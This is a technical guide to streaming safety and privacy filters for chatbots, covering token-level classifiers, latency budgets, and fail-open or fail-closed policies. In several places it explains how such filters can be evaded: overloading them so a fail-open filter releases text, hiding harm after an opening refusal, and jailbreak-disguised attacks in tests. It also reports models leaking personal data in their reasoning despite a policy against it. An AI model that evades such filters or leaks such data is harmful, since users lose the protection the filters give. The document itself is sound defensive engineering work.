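An ordinary classifier can check a reply during streaming only by rereading it from the beginning at each check. If it checks a 512-token reply after every 32 tokens, it makes 16 checks and reads 32 × (1 + 2 + … + 16) = 4,352 tokens, 8.5 times the length of the reply. A streaming classifier keeps its earlier results, so it reads each token only once.

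*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes Qwen3Guard-Stream, a widely used open streaming filter from Alibaba. It is a language model with two added classification heads, one for the user's prompt and one that grades each token of the reply as safe, controversial or unsafe. Like Anthropic's streaming classifiers, it can stop a reply partway through.

Training it required labels that show where each harmful reply turns harmful. Marking these by hand would have been slow, and people often disagree about the exact token. The researchers automated it:

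1. They cut a harmful reply off after a given token and had several language models continue it.
2. A classifier that reads full replies judged the results. If at least 85% were unsafe or controversial, the token became a candidate.
3. Another model judged whether the text up to that token was already harmful, without guessing what came next.
4. The earliest token to pass both tests marked the start of the harm, and every later token got the same label.

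The third step is necessary because the models can continue a harmless sentence in a harmful way, which would make the harm appear to start too early. In use, Qwen3Guard-Stream flags a reply only after two suspicious tokens in a row, so that a single suspicious token can't stop the reply.

HaloGuard 2.0, a model from Astroware AI with 0.8 billion parameters, also scores every token. It can classify every partial version of a reply in one forward pass because its activations at each token depend only on the prompt and the reply up to that point (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026). The score at token 50 is therefore the same whether the reply ends there or continues for another 500 tokens.

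HaloGuard stops a reply at token t if the probability of harm, p, meets either of these conditions:

pₜ ≥ 0.975, or both pₜ₋₁ ≥ 0.70 and pₜ ≥ 0.70

The higher cut-off lets the filter react to a single token, which matters when the whole harmful answer is "Yes". A rule that requires a long run of high scores would miss that answer.

NExT-Guard needs no token-level labels at all. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, argue that a classifier trained on full replies already builds up signs of danger in its activations as it reads. To find these signs, they use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, only a few of which are active at any time. They compare each feature's activity in safe and unsafe examples:

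s = (mean in unsafe − mean in safe) / (spread in unsafe + spread in safe)

The spread is the standard deviation. A feature gets a high score if it is consistently more active in unsafe text. The researchers keep the 32 or so features with the highest scores. The risk at each token is the sum of these features' activities, each multiplied by the feature's score. A developer can adapt the filter to a new rule by choosing new features, without retraining a model.

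### Accuracy compared with checking the full reply

Qwen3Guard comes in a streaming version and a full-reply version, so it is fairly easy to measure how much accuracy is lost by deciding early. On English replies, the streaming version's average F1 is two to three points lower, for example 81.8 against 83.7 for the models with four billion parameters.

HaloGuard appears to close this gap. Its average F1 on six tests was 83.63, against 83.57 for the full-reply versions of Qwen3Guard with four and eight billion parameters. However, Lenin and colleagues chose its cut-offs on the same six tests. When they chose the cut-offs on half of each test and scored the other half, the average was 83.3. They also used mistakes on these tests to decide what new training examples to write, so the score is probably still too high, even though they kept the test items themselves out of the training data. Overall,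 HaloGuard missed 19.5% of harmful replies and flagged 14.3% of harmless ones.

NExT-Guard's F1 on replies averaged 84.3. The next-best streaming classifier, the four-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream, averaged 77.0, but nearly all of this difference comes from one test.

| Test (F1) | NExT-Guard | Qwen3Guard-Stream |
|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | 88.8 | 63.7 |
| BeaverTails | 81.2 | 84.6 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 82.9 | 82.7 |

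A later comparison was much less favourable to NExT-Guard. *PGuard* (2026), which describes a competing filter from Alibaba, reports that NExT-Guard wrongly flagged an average of 44% of harmless replies on two tests designed to provoke false alarms, while Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged under 1%. On everyday conversations, NExT-Guard's rate was about 4%. These results aren't directly comparable with its designers' main results, which used a safety classifier instead of a general language model. Still, a developer should test it carefully for false alarms before using it.

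### How early the classifiers notice harm

A streaming filter also has to react in time. In a test of Qwen3Guard-Stream, people marked the first harmful sentence in 813 replies, and the classifier's first flag fell within that sentence in about 86% of cases. Replies that included the model's reasoning were harder, and the classifier found the harm within 128 tokens in about 67% of them.

The 86% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) points out that in 91% of these replies the harmful sentence was the first one, so a classifier that flagged the opening sentence of every reply would have scored 91%. The same problem may affect *PGuard*, which reports that 86% of the harmful replies it caught were flagged within the first tenth of the text. If most harmful replies are harmful from the start, a classifier can score well by reading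 only the prompt.

Lenin and colleagues tested an early version of HaloGuard on 332 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same prompt, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The classifier flagged only the harmful reply in 13.9% of the pairs, both replies in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe one. Half of its first flags on the harmful replies came at least 40 tokens before the harm began.

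The cause was the training data, in which only 2.2% of 144,721 harmful replies contained any safe text before the harm. Training on these replies therefore did little to teach the classifier to use the reply as well as the prompt. The researchers wrote 106,043 new replies in matched pairs, with about half of the harmful ones beginning with safe text. They trained a copy of the classifier on these and then averaged its parameters with the original's.

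Averaging improved the overall score but made the model worse at catching replies that turn harmful partway through, which is the main task of a streaming filter. In an earlier round, the averaged model caught 47.6% of these replies, while the newly trained copy caught 72.6%. The copy's average F1 on the standard tests was almost five points lower, at 76.3, so a developer who chose by F1 alone would pick the averaged model.

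Fang and colleagues also found that Qwen3Guard-Stream tends to flag harm too early. People marked the exact start of the harm in 300 replies, and the model often flagged a reply well before that point. NExT-Guard's flags were closer to the marked positions. But the researchers had chosen replies in which the harmful passage was easy to locate, so real replies may be harder to flag at the right point.

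### Harmless beginnings and harmful endings

Stopping a reply before the harm starts can be useful if the reply would have become harmful, but the text so far often isn't enough to tell. Lenin and colleagues give the example of a reply that begins, "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which may continue with a refusal, a textbook overview or a working recipe. Stopping the reply at that point may deny a student a useful answer, but waiting may let the reader see part of the recipe.

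Conversely, a reply can open with a refusal and then give harmful instructions anyway, or bury them in a long harmless text. A single sentence of refusal could make earlier versions of HaloGuard miss harmful content.

Kavumba and colleagues trained a classifier called StreamGuard to predict from a partial reply how harmful the rest is likely to be. They had four language models each write four continuations of the partial reply, scored all 16 for harm, and used the average as the training target. If 12 of the continuations score 1 and four score 0, the target is 0.75. StreamGuard flagged 92.6% of the 813 harmful replies by the end of the marked sentence, compared with 89.9% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. It wrongly flagged 4.5% of harmless replies, compared with 4.6% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. Most of the harm in this test starts in the first sentence, so the test provides little evidence of how well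 StreamGuard handles replies that turn harmful later.

FreoStream, from June 2026, asks for a forecast only when a cheaper check has raised an alarm. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *FreoStream*, give the example of a filter that stops at the word "overdose" in a reply about preventing overdoses. Their system works in three steps:

1. A small version of Qwen3Guard-Stream scores each token.
2. When it flags one, a second version of the same model predicts in outline how the reply will continue, reasons about the whole and gives its own verdict.
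3. The system blocks the reply only if both verdicts are "unsafe".

The researchers tested FreoStream on replies from GPT-4o, using harmless questions about sensitive subjects and harmful requests disguised by four kinds of jailbreak.

| System | Harmless questions refused | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3Guard-Stream (0.6 billion parameters) | 28.4% | 17.2% |
| FreoStream without the forecast | 28.7% | 12.0% |
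| FreoStream without the extra safety training | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Complete FreoStream | 7.2% | 12.5% |

The forecast accounts for the drop in refusals. The system blocks a reply only when both the token classifier and the forecast judge it unsafe, so the forecast can't catch harm that the classifier has missed. In this test, adding the forecast let slightly more attacks through.

The drop in successful attacks comes from extra training of the token classifier. Wang and colleagues combine two directions for each training step, g_s from ordinary safety examples and g_r from examples of forecasting and reasoning. They keep only the part of g_r that lies along g_s:

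g = g_s + c · g_s = (1 + c) · g_s

Here c measures how much of g_r lies along g_s. The combined step still follows the same line as ordinary safety training, so the reasoning examples mostly change its size. More training on safety examples could explain much of the improvement. The table has no version that received only ordinary safety training, so we can't rule this out.

FreoStream's forecast also takes time, because the second model may write up to 1,024 tokens before it reaches a verdict. The chatbot continues its reply in the meantime, so if the system shows text immediately, a reader may see more of a harmful answer than with a filter that stops at the first alarm. A developer can prevent this by pausing the display at the first alarm and resuming it if the forecast is harmless. Readers of ordinary replies would notice no difference.

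### Taking back text the reader has seen

When an asynchronous filter finds a problem, the app has to remove the text itself, because a phone number already on the screen stays there if the app only stops adding text. Microsoft's service sends an error signal, and Microsoft strongly recommends that developers build in a way to redact what is already displayed. NVIDIA's toolkit sends an error message and leaves the rest to the calling program. The app therefore needs to track which text the filter has cleared. With Microsoft's service, it can delete everything after `check_offset` and show a notice in its place.

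Deleting the text works reasonably well for an insult or clumsy advice, because the user learns that the company doesn't stand behind it, but it works badly for private information. In 2024, ChatGPT's name filter deleted half-finished answers in front of users, who could easily tell what had disappeared. A user may also have copied the text or taken a screenshot, and a voice assistant can't take back a phone number it has read aloud. If a live API key has appeared even briefly, the company should revoke it.

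A short buffer makes it much easier to withdraw text, because the system can rewrite it before the user sees it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes an experiment with a 40-token buffer. When the classifier found harm, the system discarded the unsafe text and had the model try again, up to five times. On a set of mostly harmful requests, the share of replies that another model judged safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. Users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens because of the rewriting. Lenin and colleagues also recommend a short buffer for the most serious kinds of harm, because HaloGuard can't take back the tokens written between the start of the harm and its first flag.

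Withdrawing text does not help if another program has already acted on it. Suppose a help-desk agent streams its reply to software that emails each finished paragraph to a contractor. If the filter flags the administrator's phone number two seconds after the email goes out, the help desk can delete the number from its own screen but not from the contractor's inbox. Similarly, a program that runs commands as they arrive may have deleted a file before the filter flags the command.

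Developers should use synchronous filtering for anything an agent sends to a tool, even if they show text to people immediately. This usually adds little delay. A tool normally can't start until it has the complete instruction anyway, so the only extra wait is for the final check.

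## Working out the delay a filter adds

A 60-millisecond check can delay the reader by 60 milliseconds or by more than eight seconds, depending on how much text the filter holds back. To see the difference, a developer has to measure three things separately. Time to first text is the wait from sending a prompt to seeing the first words of the reply. Total time is the wait from sending the prompt to seeing the last words. The pace of the stream is the number of tokens per second that reach the reader between the first words and the last.

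### One reply under five designs

Suppose a chatbot spends s = 0.5 seconds on the prompt, then writes a reply of N = 400 tokens (about 300 words) at v = 50 tokens per second. A chunk contains k = 50 tokens, and each check takes c = 60 milliseconds.

| Design | Time to first text | Total time | Pace (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | s = 0.5 s | s + N/v = 8.5 s | v = 50 |
| Hold the whole reply | s + N/v + c = 8.56 s | s + N/v + c = 8.56 s | Everything at once |
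| Release checked chunks while the model keeps writing | s + k/v + c = 1.56 s | s + N/v + c = 8.56 s | v = 50, in bursts |
| Release checked chunks, with the model pausing for each check | s + k/v + c = 1.56 s | s + N/v + (N/k) · c = 8.98 s | k / (k/v + c) = 47, in bursts |
| Show text at once and check it afterwards | s = 0.5 s | s + N/v = 8.5 s | v = 50 |

The table leaves out the 0.02 seconds that the model needs to write the first token.

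Holding the whole reply, the default in OpenAI's library, adds only 0.06 seconds to the total time, but the reader looks at an empty screen for 8.56 seconds instead of 0.5. If the recipient is a program that needs the complete reply before it can start, only the 0.06 seconds matter.

When output is checked in chunks, most of the wait for the first text comes from filling the first chunk, and the check adds only a small part. A developer can rearrange the formula to find the largest chunk that meets a target delay. For first text within T = 2 seconds, k can be at most v · (T − s − c) = 50 × 1.44, or 72 tokens. NVIDIA's recommended minimum of 200 tokens for checks that need context would delay the first text to 4.56 seconds. One compromise is to shorten only the first chunk. With 10 tokens, the first words appear after 0.76 seconds, but the classifier has very little context for checking them.

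Checked chunks arrive in bursts, here 50 tokens once a second. The app can smooth this out by displaying each chunk gradually, at 50 tokens per second, while the next one is on its way. The last word then appears a second later, at 9.56 seconds instead of 8.56.

Asynchronous filtering adds nothing to any of the three measurements, but it lets readers see unchecked text. The filter starts checking a chunk only when it is full, and the model writes c · v = 3 more tokens during the check. If the first token of a chunk is harmful, the reader can therefore see up to k + c · v = 53 unchecked tokens, or about 40 words. Checking every 10 tokens would reduce the maximum to 13 tokens but would take 40 checks per reply instead of eight.

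### Pausing the model or checking alongside it

If the model stops generating text during each of the eight checks, the checks add 8 × 0.06 = 0.48 seconds to the reply. This delay is easy to overlook in an eight-second reply, but it grows with the number of checks.

In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated the delay for a filter that checks after every sentence or part of a sentence. They replayed saved replies at different speeds. The average reply had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and an average check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model for every check added 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. When the model kept writing during the checks, the filter added only 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens per second, because every check except the last ran while the model was still writing.

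At 320 tokens per second, the delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds. The model now wrote a 10-token chunk in about 31 milliseconds, so each check finished roughly 5 milliseconds late and the lateness accumulated. For m chunks, the delay at the end of the reply is

extra delay = c + (m − 1) · max(0, c − k/v)

For 16 chunks this gives 36 + 15 × 4.75, or 107 milliseconds, close to the published figure. Yu and colleagues used the same average time for every check, so their result doesn't account for occasional slow checks or network delay.

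A filter can also save time when it stops a harmful reply early. On five sets of test replies, SentGuard stopped the harmful ones after 5% to 27% of their text on average, which saved between 64 and 451 tokens per reply. At 50 tokens per second, generating 451 tokens takes about nine seconds. On a typical chatbot the overall saving is small, because few replies are harmful.

### When a filter falls behind

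Kavumba and colleagues use a simple ratio to find out whether a streaming filter can keep up:

ρ = r / g

Here r is the time for one check and g is the average time the model takes to write a token. If ρ is below 1, the filter can check every token before the next one appears. Otherwise, the number of additional tokens that reach the reader before the verdict is

extra tokens = max(0, ⌈ρ⌉ − 1)

where ⌈ρ⌉ means ρ rounded up. In the worked example, r is 60 milliseconds and g is 20, so ρ is 3 and two more tokens get out. The third arrives at the same moment as the verdict.

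This formula assumes that each check starts as soon as its token exists. In the example, a filter that runs one check at a time would take 24 seconds to check all 400 tokens, while the model writes them in eight, so the filter would finish 16 seconds after the model. To keep pace, the filter has to check several tokens together, and chunks of at least ρ tokens, three in this case, are enough. The example's 50-token chunks are well above that minimum.

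Kavumba and colleagues measured their StreamGuard classifiers and two Llama 3 models on Nvidia H100 graphics processors. The last column applies their measurements to a model that writes 50 tokens per second.

| Classifier size (parameters) | Time per check | ρ with the 8-billion model (9.8 ms per token) | ρ with the 70-billion model (99.2 ms per token) | ρ at 20 ms per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
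| 0.3 billion | 2.4 ms | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 1 billion (Llama) | 3.2 ms | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| 3 billion | 6.0 ms | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| 8 billion | 9.5 ms | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.48 |

All the classifiers keep up on average, but the largest has only 3% to spare with the smaller Llama model, so a slightly slow check would put it behind. The times come from general-purpose software on otherwise idle machines. Faster software would speed up both the classifier and the chatbot, but not necessarily by the same factor, so a developer has to measure ρ again after changing either one.

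A low ratio shows only that the verdict arrives quickly. If the classifier doesn't recognise the harm until 40 tokens after it begins, the reader of an asynchronous stream sees those 40 tokens even if every check takes a millisecond.

### Where the time in one check goes

The time for a check by a language model has four parts:

check time = network + queue + reading + (tokens written − 1) · time per token

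A language model reads text relatively quickly because it processes all the tokens together, but writing is slower because each token after the first needs another run through the model. The first token adds almost no time, since the run that reads the text also produces the probabilities for it. A classifier that outputs a single token therefore spends almost all its computing time on reading.

The example's 60-millisecond check might consist of 10 milliseconds for the network, 10 in the queue and 40 for reading. If the classifier instead wrote 285 tokens of reasoning and verdict at 10 milliseconds each, the check would take 2.9 seconds. If the filter held the whole reply, the first text would appear after 11.4 seconds. If it checked 50-token chunks one at a time, it would fall further behind with every chunk, and the reply would end after 24.7 seconds.

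Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, compared filters that write different amounts. The table shows some of those with eight billion parameters.

| Filter | What it writes | Tokens written | Time per input | F1 on replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | A short verdict | 3 | 29 ms | 65.1 |
| Qwen3Guard (strict setting) | A short verdict | 12 | 64 ms | 81.3 |
| RealGuard | Verdicts, after unwritten reasoning | 15 | 57 ms | 81.6 |
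| GuardReasoner | Reasoning, then verdicts | 285 | 792 ms | 81.0 |
| ThinkGuard | A verdict, then an explanation if needed | 7, plus 433 | 38 ms, plus 1,453 ms | 79.5 |

RealGuard replaces most of its written reasoning by feeding its internal activations back into itself. After each round, it estimates whether it has reasoned enough to stop, with a limit of six rounds. The version with eight billion parameters needed 1.6 rounds on average. The one-billion-parameter version took 27 milliseconds per input, and the three-billion-parameter version took 49.

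Written reasoning adds little accuracy here. GuardReasoner takes about 12 times as long as Qwen3Guard and scores slightly lower on replies. RealGuard scores only 0.3 points higher than Qwen3Guard, so the comparison is stronger evidence that writing out reasoning adds delay than that unwritten reasoning improves accuracy.

These times are probably too low to use directly in a delay budget. Liu and colleagues processed eight inputs at once and report the time per input. GuardReasoner's 792 milliseconds for 285 tokens would mean a token every 2.8 milliseconds, while Kavumba and colleagues measured 9.8 milliseconds per token for a model of the same size on an H100. Liu and colleagues probably divided the time for the whole batch by eight. If so, RealGuard would have taken about 8 × 57 = 456 milliseconds to return its verdict on any one reply.

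An auditor may want to know why a filter blocked a reply. RealGuard uses a second small model to write an explanation on request, which takes another 218 to 245 milliseconds but doesn't delay ordinary replies. The explanation can be fluent but wrong. In one example, a user misspelled the name of the heart drug digoxin and asked whether it was fatal, and the reply was no. RealGuard passed this dangerous answer, and the second model described it as factual information.

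### Delays measured in use

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, October 2026), by researchers at the ride-hailing company Uber, contains some of the most useful measurements because they show how delay changes with load. The paper describes a filter for customer-service agents that checks both the user's request and the finished reply against a list of what each agent is supposed to do. The classifier outputs a single token, "allow" or "block".

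The test ran on one graphics processor at 5 to 50 checks per second. The median delay (P50) was 19 to 25 milliseconds, and the 90th percentile (P90) was 57 to 61 milliseconds, within the company's 100-millisecond limit. The 99th percentile (P99) rose from 77 milliseconds at 5 checks per second to over 100 at 30 and 104 at 50, but the limit officially applied only to P90.

These figures exclude the network and the rest of the application. In an earlier comparison of models, the same classifier had a median delay of 95 milliseconds. Uber's new serving software cut the delay by about 30%, which would reduce 95 milliseconds to only 67. The two tests must therefore have differed in other ways too. A developer planning a similar filter should treat 20 milliseconds as the time for the model alone.

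The comparison also shows that a bigger model can be faster. Uber's classifier has 30 billion parameters but uses only about three billion for each token. Two models with seven and eight billion parameters, which use all of them for each token, took about 170 milliseconds. A three-billion-parameter model took 81 milliseconds but approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests, while the model Uber chose approved 99% to 100%.

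Network delay can easily exceed computing time. Uber could reach OpenAI's and Anthropic's models only through those companies' servers, and the models didn't consistently meet the 100-millisecond limit. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) puts the network delay of commercial moderation services at 100 to 300 milliseconds. The paper's own prompt filter runs locally and takes 38 milliseconds in total. If the worked example's filter were on a distant server and each check took 260 milliseconds instead of 60, the first chunk would appear after 1.76 seconds. The extra 200 milliseconds would hardly be noticeable, but pausing the model for all eight checks would add 2.1 seconds in total.

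Deployed filters can be much slower than laboratory tests suggest. Arora deployed a Qwen3Guard model and measured an added delay of 1 to 1.5 seconds (*An Introduction to Real-Time Guardrails using Qwen3Guard*, 2025). The example's model writes a 50-token chunk in one second, so a filter that takes 1.25 seconds per check would fall behind by a quarter of a second per chunk. By the formula for overlapping checks, the reply would end three seconds late. Chunks of 63 tokens or more would prevent the backlog, but the last check would still add 1.25 seconds.

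### Queues and slow outliers

A check has to wait in a queue when the classifier is busy with others. For a server that handles one check at a time, with requests arriving at random, a standard estimate of the average time is

average time = a / (1 − u)

where a is the average computing time and u is the share of time the server is busy. If a is 40 milliseconds, the average is 80 milliseconds at half load and 400 at 90% load. A server that processes several checks together does better than this, but its delay also rises steeply near full load. Uber kept its processor below 65% in the tests.

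Dividing replies into chunks multiplies the number of checks. At 30 checks per second, the point where Uber's P99 passed 100 milliseconds, one processor can check 30 whole replies per second but fewer than four replies of eight chunks each. Companies often give the filter much less computing capacity than the main model, so it overloads first when traffic rises, according to tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026). The blog recommends running load tests with the filters on, since tests without them miss this problem.

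A reply with more checks is also more likely to include an unusually slow one. P99 is the time that 1% of checks exceed. If the eight checks of a reply are independent, the chance that at least one is slower than P99 is 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%. With 16 checks it is 15%, and with 40 it is 33%. In practice, slow checks tend to come together when the server is busy, so they affect fewer replies than this calculation predicts, but an affected reply may have several.

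How much a slow check matters depends on the design. Suppose the third of the eight checks takes 1.5 seconds instead of 0.06.

| Design | Effect of the slow check |
|---|---|
| Checked chunks, model keeps writing | The third chunk arrives 1.44 seconds late. The stream is back on schedule by the fifth, and the total time doesn't change. |
| Checked chunks, model pauses | Everything from the third chunk onwards arrives 1.44 seconds late. |
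| Text shown at once | The reader can see up to 50 + 1.5 × 50 = 125 unchecked tokens instead of 53. |

A slow check is easy to miss when testing the asynchronous design, so a developer using this design should measure the number of unchecked tokens at P99 as well as on average.

### Running checks in parallel and reusing results

A filter can run its detectors for personal data and harmful content at the same time. If the first takes 174 milliseconds, the median Hsu and Berlin measured for OpenAI's Privacy Filter, and the second takes 60, they take 234 milliseconds in sequence but only 174 in parallel. In parallel, the slower detector sets the delay, so speeding up the other does not reduce it. According to tianpan.co, teams that run their checks in sequence often discover that the checks, not the model, account for most of the delay in their slowest requests.

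Running checks in parallel doesn't eliminate slow outliers. With three independent detectors, about 3% of replies wait for at least one detector that exceeds its own P99 latency. Some checks also have to run in sequence. If a safety classifier must not receive personal data, for example because another company runs it, it can start only after the redactor has finished.

A cascade runs its stages in sequence so that only some replies go through the slower one. Suppose the first stage takes 20 milliseconds and sends 5% of replies to a second stage that takes another 300. The average delay is 20 + 0.05 × 300 = 35 milliseconds. If the stage times are constant, P90 is 20 milliseconds and P99 is 320. The average alone doesn't show that one reply in twenty is delayed 16 times as long as the rest.

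Storing earlier results can reduce the reading time. In Uber's system, instructions and rules that are the same for every request make up about 93% of the tokens the classifier reads. The server processes them once and keeps the result, so each check processes only the remaining 7%. This works only if the fixed text comes first, because the activations at each token depend on everything before it. A developer who puts the date or the user's name at the top of the classifier's prompt loses this time saving.

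A server can also store whole verdicts for text that comes up often, such as a standard greeting. It should reuse a verdict only if the user's question, the reply and the filter's rules are all the same.

Uber also limits the classifier's input to 4,096 tokens. About 2.1% of its production traffic is longer, and the server rejects those inputs without using the graphics processor. The limit protects other requests from a single huge input. But the classifier gives no verdict on rejected inputs, so the developer still has to decide what to do with them.

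### Time-outs and filter failures

A time-out limits how long a check can delay a reply. If the example's filter times out after 200 milliseconds, holding the whole reply takes at most 8.7 seconds. But each time-out leaves some text unchecked. If each check independently has a 0.2% chance of timing out, about 1.6% of eight-chunk replies contain at least one unchecked chunk (1 − 0.998⁸).

The filter can release unchecked text, which engineers call failing open, or block it, which they call failing closed. The same choice arises when the filter crashes or the company has used up its quota with the vendor. Products make different choices by default:

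- Microsoft releases the text. Microsoft's *Content filtering* already described this behaviour in 2024.
- Cloudflare, whose gateway relays requests to language models, blocks the request if the developer has chosen to block any category of harm and the safety model doesn't respond, according to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*.
- LangWatch, another gateway, replaces an unchecked reply with an error. Developers can choose to release it instead, an option the company suggests for low-risk redaction.
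- The gateway LiteLLM returns an error if it can't reach the Vigil Guard filter, but developers can change this too, according to LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard*.

A product can also treat two kinds of failure differently. Fiddler's filter, which the company demonstrates on prompts, is set by default to block text if the gateway can't reach the filter, but to release it if the filter responds and one of its internal checks fails or times out. A developer who tests only by disconnecting the filter would see a block and could wrongly conclude that nothing gets through unchecked.

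The argument for releasing replies while the filter is down is that blocking them affects every user, even though most replies are harmless. Suppose a help desk sends 1,000 replies an hour, one in 10,000 would contain a private phone number, and the filter is down for an hour. Blocking would leave 1,000 employees without an answer to avoid exposing an average of 0.1 phone numbers. If the worst likely result is a rude remark or a colleague's number, releasing the replies seems reasonable.

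This calculation fails when someone is trying to get past the filter. An attacker could slow the filter down by asking for an extremely long reply, which takes longer to check, or by sending enough requests to overload the classifier. If the filter releases text after a time-out, this can defeat it. For weapons instructions, live API keys or commands that an agent will run, it is safer to block the text after a time-out.

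A developer can apply different policies to different replies. Patterns and lists of known secrets need little computing and can run on the same machine as the application, so they can keep working when a remote classifier is down. The application could then release replies on low-risk subjects that pass these checks and block the rest. In a chunked stream, it can also hold the unchecked chunk and retry the classifier once while the model continues writing. A second attempt that takes 200 milliseconds causes only a short pause, but many retries would add load to a filter that may already be overloaded.

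TrueFoundry, which also sells a gateway, recommends introducing a filter in stages. At first, the filter only records what it would have blocked. In the next stage, it blocks violations, but text still goes through if the filter fails. The last stage, used where rules require it, also blocks text when the filter fails. The first stage is a good time to measure delay because, according to agentgateway, an external filter takes as long and costs as much when it only records violations as when it blocks them.

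Logging a filter's results can be mistaken for protection. According to a preview of Cloudflare's documentation from August 2026, the service checks streamed replies on one of its interfaces and logs the result but still sends the reader the full text, so the check adds no delay.

Whichever policy a developer chooses, the application should count the replies it sends without a verdict from the filter. Readers get these replies without waiting for the filter to finish, so an outage can make the delay figures look better.

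## Testing the filter and setting its thresholds

A filter that never times out may still miss half the phone numbers, or mask so many order numbers that users lose patience with it. A developer can find this out in seven steps:

1. Collect a sample of real replies.
2. Label them according to a written policy.
3. Plant test strings that the filter should catch.
4. Measure misses and false alarms for each category and language.
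5. Set a threshold for each category, which is the score at which the filter acts.
6. Run the filter on live traffic without letting it change any reply.
7. Let it act, and keep measuring.

### Real replies and a written policy

The test sample should come from the product's own traffic, because public test collections are tidier than real prompts. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that look for jailbreaks in a model's internal signals. They set each threshold to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in a curated collection. On harmless prompts from real users, one detector then flagged 12% to 27%, depending on the model it guarded. Setting the thresholds on real prompts instead cut its false alarms to 3–5%, but on Llama 2 the share of attacks it caught fell from 97% to 57%.

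The policy has to settle awkward cases before anyone starts labelling. Hsu and Berlin wrote a definition with four parts for each type of data. For card numbers, these are:

- **Scope:** the last four digits count if the text identifies them, but the security code doesn't.
- **Evidence:** the text must present the number as a card number.
- **Span:** the label covers the number without the words around it.
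- **Edge cases:** a card number that fails its checksum still counts.

*REDACT* (2026), a test collection in 25 languages, records whether each item is really disclosed, hypothetical, already redacted or only partly visible. Labellers need the user's question and the source of the data as well as the reply. If two people label part of the sample separately, their disagreements show where the policy is vague.

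### Planting test strings

A random sample of replies is good for measuring false alarms but contains few leaks. If one reply in 1,000 has a leak, 5,000 replies contain about five, too few to measure recall. The developer therefore adds invented phone numbers, keys and names, some directly in replies and some in the documents and tool results that the model reads. Scoring is easy because the developer knows which strings to look for, whereas confirming that a reply leaks memorised data requires the training data.

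The planted items should vary in format, language and surrounding text. In *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (2025), experts wrote texts in six fields, such as finance and healthcare, and inserted invented personal data. The texts ranged from under 21 words to 4,500. The study's own system found 60.5% of the data, while a standard name recogniser found 36.2%.

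A detector with a good average score can still do badly on some languages or categories of data. Hsu and Berlin's detector found 100% of the card, tax and social security numbers in English examples, but only 65% of those in Hindi and Telugu. Uppala found that OpenAI's Privacy Filter was much weaker on names than on email addresses.

### Planted data in reasoning traces

In *Safer Reasoning Traces* (March 2026), Ahrend, Eder and colleagues tested how often models repeat personal data from the prompt while reasoning. They gave six models an invented piece of personal data of one of 11 types, such as a name or card number, and then asked for it, under a policy against repeating personal data. One version of the prompt asked directly, and the other asked the model to reason step by step. The researchers ran each combination 100 times and counted a leak if the item reappeared in the reasoning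 or the answer.

The average leak rate was 52% with the direct question and 86% with the prompt for step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning may not have caused the whole increase, because that prompt also required a "final answer" field. Both prompts asked for the planted item, so the rates don't measure how often a model reveals data that nobody requested.

In a second experiment, the researchers limited the length of the reasoning. The table gives the share of 90 runs that leaked.

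| Model | No reasoning | 138 tokens | 345 tokens | 690 tokens | 1,035 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47% | 53% | 53% | 50% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 | 27% | 47% | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| Mixtral | 73% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Qwen3 | 46% | 93% | 90% | 87% | 87% |
| o3 | 2% | 0% | 14% | 49% | 57% |

Turning on reasoning raised the leak rate for four of the models, but allowing more reasoning made little difference. OpenAI's o3 leaked more with each increase in its token limit above 138, partly because lower limits often cut its replies short.

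The researchers then tested five filters. One was a set of rules that matched simple signs, such as an @ in an email address. Another was a lexical classifier, which classified a text by its words and word pairs. The other three were GLiNER2, a recent member of the GLiNER family, and two language models acting as judges. The researchers scored each filter with an F1 weighted by risk. Names, sex, jobs and employers have a weight of one, card and social security numbers a weight of nine, and everything else a weight of three.

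| Model that wrote the reply | Rules | Lexical classifier | GLiNER2 | o4-mini as judge | Claude Opus as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.671 | 0.261 | 0.982 | 0.923 | **0.998** |
| Mixtral | 0.694 | 0.500 | 0.962 | 0.761 | **0.995** |
| Qwen3 | 0.696 | 0.163 | 0.882 | 0.652 | **0.964** |
| o3 | 0.674 | 0.442 | **0.933** | 0.876 | 0.666 |
| Claude Opus | 0.421 | 0.377 | **0.668** | 0.490 | 0.566 |
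| DeepSeek-R1 | **0.637** | 0.118 | 0.619 | 0.393 | 0.256 |
| Average | 0.632 | 0.310 | **0.841** | 0.682 | 0.741 |

Claude Opus had the highest unweighted recall, 85% against 56% for GLiNER2, but GLiNER2 did better on the most sensitive numbers. The rules covered only 7 of the 11 types of personal data, and their phone pattern required a plus sign, so they would miss a number like 555-0142.

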